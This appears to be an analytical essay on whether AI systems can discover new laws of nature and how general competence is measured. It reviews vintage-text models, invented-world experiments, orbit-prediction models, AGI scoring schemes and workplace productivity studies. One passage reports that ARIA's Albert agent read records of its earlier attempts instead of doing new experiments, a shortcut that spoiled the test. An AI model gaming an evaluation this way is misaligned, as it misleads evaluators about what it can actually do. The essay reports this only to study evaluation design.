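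Hla tested directly whether a language model could find laws of physics it was not taught. Its training text stops before 1900, so it predates quantum theory and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. He gave the model four physics problems and trained it further to favor the kinds of answer that another language model, acting as judge, preferred. The model's answers occasionally contained correct fragments, but Hla doubts how much these show, and the experiment's design supports his doubts.

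Correct fragments can appear by luck. If a model writes 300 independent answers, each with a 1 per cent chance of including a sentence a modern physicist would accept, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A reader who knows modern physics will spot that sentence, but that doesn't mean the model could have rejected its wrong answers without already knowing the right one, as Einstein had to.

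The judge may also have helped. A modern language model has read modern physics, so its verdicts carry information about the answer. One yes or no gives at most one bit, but thousands of verdicts could lead a model to a theory it would never have reached from old books alone. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report a harmless example of such influence. They used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge how well talkie followed instructions, and after this training an earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites.

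In April 2026, talkie was the largest vintage model its developers knew of. It cannot be used to test whether a model could discover general relativity, because its training text extends fifteen years past the theory's publication. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on what machines can compute, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopiers. They report no results on these.

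The experiments did test programming, which nobody in 1930 could have read about. Vintage models were given a few short Python programs as examples and had 100 attempts at writing a new program for each problem. They did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, although larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. The vintage models' correct answers were all either single lines or small changes to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, the model received a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. It wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus.

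Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but few one-character changes to that program would even run, so with 100 attempts a model could find the right one by trial and error. The result is better evidence that a model can adapt a pattern to a subject that is new to it, which is a small case of transfer and well short of a new theory.

The writer Adam Mastroianni, quoted in Popular Science, has a more basic objection. If someone had trained an AI on everything the ancient Greeks knew and asked it how to land on the Moon, he argues, it would have answered that nobody can, because the Moon is a god. The example is a little unfair to the Greeks, since the philosopher Anaxagoras taught that the Moon was made of earth, but it describes a real tendency. Asked about the year 2026, talkie predicted that steamships would link London and New York in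 ten days, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The liner Bremen had already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929. Talkie seems to have repeated an assumption common in older books instead of starting from the best knowledge of 1930. To overturn a theory, a system first has to know the latest evidence against it.

### Leaks and small models

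Later knowledge can also get into the training text. A 1925 book may have a preface from 1960 or footnotes added by a later editor, and a library may list the wrong date. Levine and colleagues built a program to filter out such documents, but an early version of talkie still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Questioning a model is not a reliable way to find such leaks, since this version answered no when someone asked it whether a second world war was coming.

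Even a small leak could spoil an Einstein test. An encyclopedia article on relativity might run to 10,000 tokens, which is one part in 26 million of talkie's training text. If a vintage model produced the theory, the testers would have to search its whole training text for such an article before believing the result.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, were more careful about this with TypewriterLM. When they trained it to answer questions, they limited its answers to words that appear in their historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events that measures what the model knows and whether its knowledge stops at the cutoff, which makes leaks easier to detect. However, a 1913 cutoff still lets in the equivalence principle.

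All of these models are small, so we can learn little from their failures. In 2022 DeepMind researchers estimated that, for a fixed amount of computing, a language model does best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Hla's model and TypewriterLM had about a third as many tokens per parameter. The text is also poor, because software read it from scanned pages. In one of Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on such scans learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on copies typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. More accurate software tends to insert modern facts into the old texts.

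It helps to check whether a modern model of the same size would succeed. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on web pages, with the same design and amount of computing. The twin beat talkie on most tests, even after they removed questions that nobody could have answered in 1930, but the two performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Nobody would expect the twin to find a new theory of gravity, so talkie's failure to find one would not show that the cause was old text or language models in general.

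Larger vintage models should make the test more informative. In April the team was training a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text were available. That would be enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT, which is still far weaker than the systems people want to know about. Books from before 1911 are much scarcer than books from before 1931, and their supply is fixed.

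### Research problems with the answers removed

Researchers can test a current model on discoveries made after its training ended, instead of going back a century. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. Mishra and colleagues had first described a more ambitious project to turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without technical terms. The conference papers report more modest discoveries, but a current model is much less likely to have read them.

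One language model read the summary of each paper and wrote out the problem without the solution. A second proposed a solution, criticised its own draft and revised it. An outside critic, usually a different model, then accepted or rejected the result. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, marked the accepted solutions. It was also the best solver, and it judged over 70 per cent of its own solutions successful, meaning feasible and likely to solve the problem. At most 19 per cent matched what the human researchers had done.

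Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems and not just recalling answers. They also asked 20 AI researchers to compare model solutions with published ones from 2026, without telling them which was which. When the researchers expressed a preference, they judged the model's solution the better answer to the problem 73.5 per cent of the time and the more original one 65 per cent of the time. But the researchers often disagreed with one another, and their agreement on whether a proposal solved the problem was only slightly better than chance.

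More seriously, nobody carried out any of the proposals, so the models' solutions only had to sound convincing, whereas the human solutions had survived experiments. Le Verrier's proposal that there was a planet Vulcan would have scored very well under such a scheme, even though it was false. The scores also depended on the marker. When the model Qwen did the marking, the best solver's success rate rose from 74 to 84 per cent, and the rate for solutions Qwen had drafted rose from 44 to 67 per cent.

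The failures are more informative for the synthesis view. In one problem, an AI agent wastes time because it waits for each action to finish before starting the next. The human researchers borrowed an idea from computer processors, which predict the next instruction and start on it early. Both models that Mishra and colleagues describe proposed storing old results and making the code run faster, which is reasonable, but the agent would still wait for each action to finish. In another problem, the human researchers borrowed an idea from how nerve cells fire, and the models again proposed standard methods.

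The models did better when the solution lay closer to the problem's own field. One problem asked for a memory system that could handle data arranged like a family tree. Both models had the same idea as the human researchers, which was to move a known type of memory network into a curved space where branching structures fit more easily. Mishra and colleagues infer that models can recombine methods within a field but fail when they must bring one in from a distant field. A few examples cannot show how often this happens, and the models tested were not the strongest available. If the pattern holds, models are weak in the ability that the synthesis view values most.

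### Worlds with invented laws

A leak is impossible if the law has never existed outside the experimenter's computer. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, used this approach in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes how Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built a system called Albert and placed it in five simulated worlds, which covered chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and networks of cause and effect. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed completely from those on Earth.

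Albert is a set of roles that a language model plays in turn. Each world has between three and six instruments, and Albert starts by trying them out. It then proposes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, picks the most useful experiment, runs it and records the result. It repeats these steps until it decides that it has the whole theory or until 24 hours have passed. When the record gets too long, it writes a summary.

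ARIA ran every model three times in each world and kept the best run. The two newest models did as follows:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | all rules but one | all rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology, genetics, physics | at most 3 of 5 in each | at most 3 of 5 in each |

GPT-5.5 worked out five rules of an invented chemistry by doing experiments, which is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat or slightly adapt what they have read. Scores had risen sharply in the six months before the study, so results from June 2026 probably understate what later models can do.

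The scoring is generous, though. Keeping the best of three runs raises the numbers even if the model never improves. If a model has an independent 40 per cent chance of finding each of five rules in a run, it will find two on average, but its best run out of three will average about 2.9. ARIA also gave no penalty for wrong rules, so a system could get full marks by listing fifty guesses of which five were right, which would not amount to having a theory. But a rule that was nearly right earned nothing.

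There were rules in ecology, genetics and physics that no model found, and the same model could be excellent in one world and weak in another. This unevenness does not fit the idea that models have a single ability to find laws. But it could also come from the worlds, because some rules may be harder to detect with the available instruments. Outsiders can't check whether this is so, because ARIA keeps the rules secret to stop future models from reading them. ARIA also warns that if language models helped write the worlds, the worlds may contain rules that such models can easily guess.

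The early runs also had a leak. When old records were visible on the computer, Albert sometimes looked through its previous attempts instead of doing new experiments. ARIA points out that this is sensible, since any scientist would read earlier notes. But it ruins the test, so the team had to isolate each run from earlier records.

Albert also had much less to do than Newton. The instruments already measured the relevant quantities, whereas early physicists had to work out that mass and acceleration were worth measuring. Finding five separate rules is also not unification. A test closer to Newton's achievement would use a world in which all five rules followed from one deeper law, and Albert would have to find that law. ARIA's worlds test whether a model can discover regularities by experiment, a necessary step before unifying them.

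### Searching without a theory

ARIA's second task, the Alloy Benchmark, is closer to practical work. Albert has 40 base compounds that affect each other in unexpected ways, and it must mix them to maximize a quality of the resulting material, such as hardness. Each experiment uses points. There are 658,008 ways to choose just five of the compounds, without counting the different amounts of each. Albert cannot try every mixture, so it has to judge when finding a better one is no longer worth the points.

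A system can do this without understanding why a mixture works, by making a mixture, measuring it, and keeping only the changes that help. Engineers often use standard optimisation programs that work roughly this way. A theory of how the compounds interact would reduce the number of experiments needed, but the score depends only on the material and the number of experiments saved. In the five worlds, by contrast, a system that could make every instrument show a high reading would score nothing unless it stated the rules.

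ARIA ran four models 50 times each in several set-ups. In the simplest, Albert used only the instruments. In others, it could also write its own programs, keep notes on good strategies between runs, or both. The extra tools helped surprisingly little. Sometimes Albert wrote a useful optimiser, but sometimes it spent most of the run building and repairing an overcomplicated one. This failure has more to do with judging how much effort a task deserves than with scientific intelligence.

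Four models are too few to tell whether the models that are best at finding laws are also best at finding alloys. The two benchmarks do offer a way to test this, since they use the same system and similar instruments but differ in whether they reward an explanation or a result.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Another kind of experiment tests whether a model that makes excellent predictions has found the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws. They recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. The model had the same basic design as a language model, but its only input was coordinates.

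The model became very accurate at predicting a planet's position. Its error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that assumes the planet stays where it is. It could also continue an orbit for a hundred steps in solar systems that were not in its training data.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model had learned about gravity by studying how it handled a new task. Many rules fit a small number of examples, so any learner has to favour some over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. Someone who knows Newton's theory will favour rules that involve masses, distances and speeds. The researchers trained copies of the model on 100 small sets of examples, each following a simple rule of that kind. The copies did not generalise as a Newtonian would, and often gave different answers for planets in nearly the same situation and similar answers for planets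 in very different ones.

The researchers then trained the model on 9,000 simulated systems to predict the strength of the force on each planet, and tested it on another 1,000. Light and heavy planets follow the same path around a heavy sun, so the orbit does not reveal the planet's mass. For this reason, the researchers also gave the model two correct force values from each test system. Within a test system, only the planet's distance from the sun then mattered, and the force should have fallen with the square of that distance.

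The model's predictions did not follow this pattern. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and ran it on five samples of the predictions. It returned five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

Three of the five did not include distance. When the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and speeds, the same program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions every time.

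Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. That may read too much into the formulas, because a program that must fit a formula to poor predictions will always return one, and the result can depend on accidents in the sample. The evidence more firmly shows that the model could predict orbits, as Kepler did, but had no single law of force, like Newton's, that it could apply to a new task.

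The team found a similar gap in models trained on the board game Othello, which almost always chose legal moves. When the researchers trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its mistaken board were frequently the same as on the real one. The model had retained just enough information about the board to make its predictions. Models that represented the board better also tended to do better at new tasks, such as working out which player had more pieces along the edge. In this small case, finding the structure behind the data helped a system do more kinds of tasks, so advocates of either view could cite this result as support.

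### Knowing a law and using it

The orbit model is less than a hundredth of the size of talkie, and its training data included no text about physics. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on three leading language models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet around its sun and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces.

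Someone who makes the right guess can do this with a little arithmetic. In the published example, the sun is at the origin, and the number is 0.00002908 when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance there is 26.06² + 7.01², or 728.3, and multiplying it by the number gives 0.02118. Under Newton's law, this product is the same everywhere on the orbit. At (−20.28, −15.66) the squared distance is 656.5, so the missing number must be 0.02118 / 656.5, or 0.0000323.

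All three models could have recited Newton's law but did not recognize that it applied, so most of their predictions were poor. This differs from the failure that worries Zahavy, because the task required no new idea. The same failure would matter just as much in an office, where people are rarely told which rule a problem requires. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may well do better.

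### Kepler's model and Newton's

The follow-up study *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to its poor internal map of space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow strips and given each strip its own token. At the start of training, nothing about the tokens indicated that strip 3,000 was next to strip 3,001. The map was still imprecise after 20 billion tokens of training, and without reliable distances the model could not work out a force that depends on distance.

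Liu and colleagues gave their own model ordinary coordinates instead. With these coordinates, small errors built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers therefore added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from them. The model then predicted orbits well but still had not found Newton's law.

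They then varied how many earlier positions the model was given. When it was given up to 100, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its internal numbers almost perfectly, and the force much less well. When it was given only the last two positions, the opposite was true. The model had fitted an ellipse and followed it, as Kepler would have done, when it had the longer history, but had computed a force when it had only two positions.

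Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If r is the position and Δt the time between observations, then approximately

next r = 2 × (current r) − (previous r) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms give where the planet would be if it kept moving in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1, the sun's pull there is 1 and Δt is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. In a straight line it would reach (1.020, 0.199). The pull shifts it by 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is where the real orbit goes.

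The formula also makes the result less surprising. A model that sees only two positions can't fit an ellipse accurately, and whatever it adds to the straight line has to equal the acceleration. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs exactly two. That limit left almost no alternative to computing the force, though it didn't give the model the formula for gravity.

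The Keplerian version also predicted better, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore have chosen the model without the law. This supports Zahavy's point that reducing prediction errors need not lead a system to a deeper theory. But the result also depends on the data, which contained only orbits, so a law that also worked for falling stones would have done little to improve the model's predictions.

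Even the Newtonian version had learned only a small part of Newton's theory. Liu and colleagues used the same sun in every simulation, so the model could not have learned how the force depends on mass. It also never stated a law. The researchers found the force inside it because they knew what to look for, but they would not know this for an undiscovered law. They acknowledge that an independent AI physicist would need a way to search its own workings for simple relationships and write them down.

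## Tests and field studies of practical competence

Nobody can test a system on everything that people do, so every measure of breadth depends heavily on someone's choice of tasks and of a rule for combining the results. In 2025, for example, the best AI models matched professionals on nearly half the tasks in one test of paid work and on almost none in another.

### Grading generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades breadth and quality separately. Its grid has a column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, and a column for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The rows rate how well each system performs compared with people. Above the lowest level, the comparison includes only people with the relevant skill,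 so a system that writes English is compared with fluent writers.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | Median skilled adult | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
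| Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None |

A general system is placed at a level if it meets that level's standard on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that leading language models were "Competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "Emerging" at most other tasks, including mathematics. They therefore classed these models as "Emerging AGI", a rating that is now dated. On the same grid, the imagined physics system would be superhuman but narrow, like AlphaFold, and the imagined office system would be general.

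Shane Legg co-wrote the scheme, which keeps a principle from his earlier work with Hutter, that a grade should depend on what a system can do and not on how it does it. The grade therefore doesn't depend on how a thinker arrived at an idea, which is what Deutsch asks about.

The scheme came without a standard list of tasks, so nobody can say exactly when a system has mastered "most" of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) also objected, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, that the scheme's two columns made generality all or nothing, and they proposed five degrees instead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also reports this objection.

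*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, each worth up to 10 points, using tests adapted from those that psychologists use on people. A system with 100 points would be an AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
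|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 had an uneven profile, which Hassabis calls "jagged". It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person with this profile could do the accounts but would not remember someone they had met the day before.

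The total doesn't show this because strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A system with 5.7 points in every ability would also score 57, although an employer would use it quite differently. A system could score 90 without being able to retain anything new. The equal weights are a convention too. If storing memories counted for 30 points and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44. The heavier weight seems more realistic for running an office, where so much of the work depends on remembering what happened last week.

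Hendrycks and colleagues publish the full profile alongside the total score, which they say does not directly predict automation. They measure abilities that educated people commonly have and leave professional know-how to other tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a more recent Google framework, argues that existing efforts still miss part of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance.

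### Tests of paid work

OpenAI defines AGI in its charter by economically valuable work, and its researchers have since built a test of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They selected 44 occupations from the nine largest sectors of the American economy, choosing those that pay the most in total wages and consist mainly of computer work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task calls for a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and often includes reference files. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

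Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people on 220 of the tasks, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6 per cent of the time. Pairs of experts agreed only 71 per cent of the time. The experts may also have recognised some of the models by their style, such as the frequent em dashes in the work of OpenAI's models.

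Some failures came more from not checking the work than from lack of skill. An experienced employee looks over a document before sending it without being told, but over half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues then wrote a prompt telling the model to check its work, partly by converting the pages to images and looking at them. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

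These scores date from October 2025, and today's models are considerably stronger. But OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra when it released the model in September 2026 and said it might be AGI. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that this leaves open whether Astra meets the economic standard in OpenAI's own definition of AGI.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test made up of 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects include game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. An AI agent received the client's brief and files. Evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. When the test launched in October 2025, the best agent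 succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time. Nearly every project failed, so this is weak evidence that the evaluators were reliable. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time. Even so, a few wrong verdicts would not change the conclusion that the agents did very badly.

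In both tests, the AI had to do at least as well as a professional, so the difference between 47.6 and 2.5 per cent probably comes mostly from the tasks. The freelance projects take longer, and fewer of them consist of programming, research or writing, where language models are strongest. When a system is much better at some tasks than others, the mix of tasks can determine its score. A system that succeeds at 60 per cent of writing tasks and 1 per cent of design tasks would score about 54 per cent on a test that is nine-tenths writing and one-tenth design, and about 7 per cent if those proportions were reversed.

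Neither test covers a whole job. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require human interaction. Neither therefore measures the work the imagined office system does with angry customers.

### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives the same tasks to the model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches a chosen success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the model may finish much sooner.

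A 50 per cent horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance. Suppose a model has even odds of success on tasks that take a person an hour, and that its odds halve whenever the length of the task doubles. Its odds are then 2 to 1 (67 per cent) on half-hour tasks and 4 to 1 (80 per cent) on fifteen-minute tasks. It reaches 99 per cent, the kind of reliability needed for payroll, only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds.

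METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists 50 per cent horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In the January table, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, a rate of about 17-fold a year. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, or about 8-fold a year.

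METR's current tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR cannot tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to produce because a skilled person has to spend days or weeks on each one to establish its length.

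The horizon also applies only to the kinds of task in METR's collection. A model with a 16-hour horizon in programming may still fail a two-hour design project, and the Remote Labor Index suggests that many do.

### Learning unfamiliar games

A system can score high on tests of professional work by practicing similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how a system learns something new. It continues the series that began with Chollet's puzzles and closely matches his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, measures efficiency by the number of actions a system needs to solve an environment it has never seen.

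Each environment is a small game on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), a study of how agents learn such games, lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers use for evaluation, and 55 that they reserve for a competition.

For each level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it gets 1 per cent. The squaring prevents a system from doing well by trying everything. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. People can solve every game, but an average person would not score 100 per cent. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per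 cent on the public games.

All the leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives two sets of results for Astra on the 55 evaluation games. Each set used a different harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
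|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, a model can take notes during a game, but it has to decide what to write down, and it loses the private reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning from one request to the next and replaces the game record with a summary when it gets too long (compaction).

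OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same problem in July. The official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol work out each game anew at every move, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the model's reasoning between moves and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

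The results for Astra also suggest that memory matters more than extra reasoning in these games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness with it set to the maximum. At "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from how the adapter handles the game's history.

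Astra's 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing it with other companies' models, which were tested in the same harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in that harness, so headlines that compared this score with Astra's 99.9 per cent, as TNW's early coverage did, mixed results from different conditions. The 99.9 per cent figure is more informative about what an AI system can learn, because the human players could also remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

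With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. By Chollet's standard of efficiency, which concerns how much experience a learner needs, it did better than people. But it was much more expensive, which would also matter to an employer. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game.

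### What happens at work

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured this by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

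The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other things besides AI changed in that time, so He et al. compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and adjusted for the change in output among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those colleagues go from 20 to 24, her output is 1.5 times as high and theirs is 1.2 times as high. The estimated effect of AI is then 1.5 / 1.2, or a 1.25-fold increase.

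By this method, AI had raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer adopted AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as the developer used it more. The study was observational, since developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the view of He and colleagues, these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

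The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It set no limit on spending on the tools, and its average monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound, not typical of the industry.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly. On the largest estimate, developers were doing more than twice as much coding for each release.

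McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect of AI on earnings before interest and taxes did not rise over the same period and remained below half. The survey cannot show how capable the agents are, because it relies on managers' own reports and a company may spend its early savings on the cost of adopting AI.

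### From test scores to results

Simple arithmetic explains part of the gap. Suppose, as an invented example, that a release takes ten days, four for coding and six for planning, review and testing. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, it takes 1.4 days, but the other work still takes six, so the release takes 7.4 days. The team can then produce only about 35 per cent more releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang could therefore find a huge rise in coding and a modest rise in releases even if the AI did the coding perfectly.

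Tests also remove much of the work of deciding what to do. In GDPval, the request contains everything the model needs, and scores fall when the researchers provide less context. At work, people often have to discover the task themselves. The imagined physics system failed to notice that the printer lease had run out, and a test that asked it to renew the lease would not reveal that failure.

A model that is often right still creates work if someone has to check for its errors. GDPval's average task takes an expert seven hours. If checking the AI's version takes one hour, and the expert has to redo the 52 per cent of tasks where it is not good enough, the average task takes 1 + 0.52 × 7, or about 4.6 hours. If checking takes four hours, the total rises to 7.6 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. A sufficiently reliable system needs far less checking, and an average score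 does not capture that benefit.

Unwritten local knowledge also causes trouble for AI. An old program may contain a line of code that looks like a mistake but prevents a fault that only two colleagues remember. In He and colleagues' study, AI raised output by 44 per cent in collections of code that the company had created since 2022. In older ones the estimate was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. The newer code also uses more modern technology, so local knowledge may not be the whole explanation. A similar difference could help explain why other findings that He and colleagues cite seem to conflict. Developers worked 21 to 56 per cent faster with AI in experiments with short, separate tasks, but experienced developers working on open-source software were 19 per cent slower with the tools of early 2025.

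Human attention was the clearest limit at the company. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not later have to reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but does not rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair.

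Some of the gap between models' test scores and their results at work may close with time. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, but saw productivity gains only when they also reorganised work and trained people. The same could be true of AI. So a model with weak results at work may still be capable, though high test scores do not prove that it could take over a job.

### Many skills or one ability

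A defender of the synthesis view can accept all of these scores and still deny that they show general intelligence. A model trained on thousands of kinds of task will acquire thousands of skills. It may then handle most office work without understanding the principles behind it, because most office work resembles tasks it was trained on.

There is good evidence that some high scores come about this way. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-designed harness, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had supplied the understanding, which did not transfer to the unfamiliar game.

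Opus 5 is a less clear case. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares its results on ARC-AGI-3 and on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks training on similar games would explain this pattern, but his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

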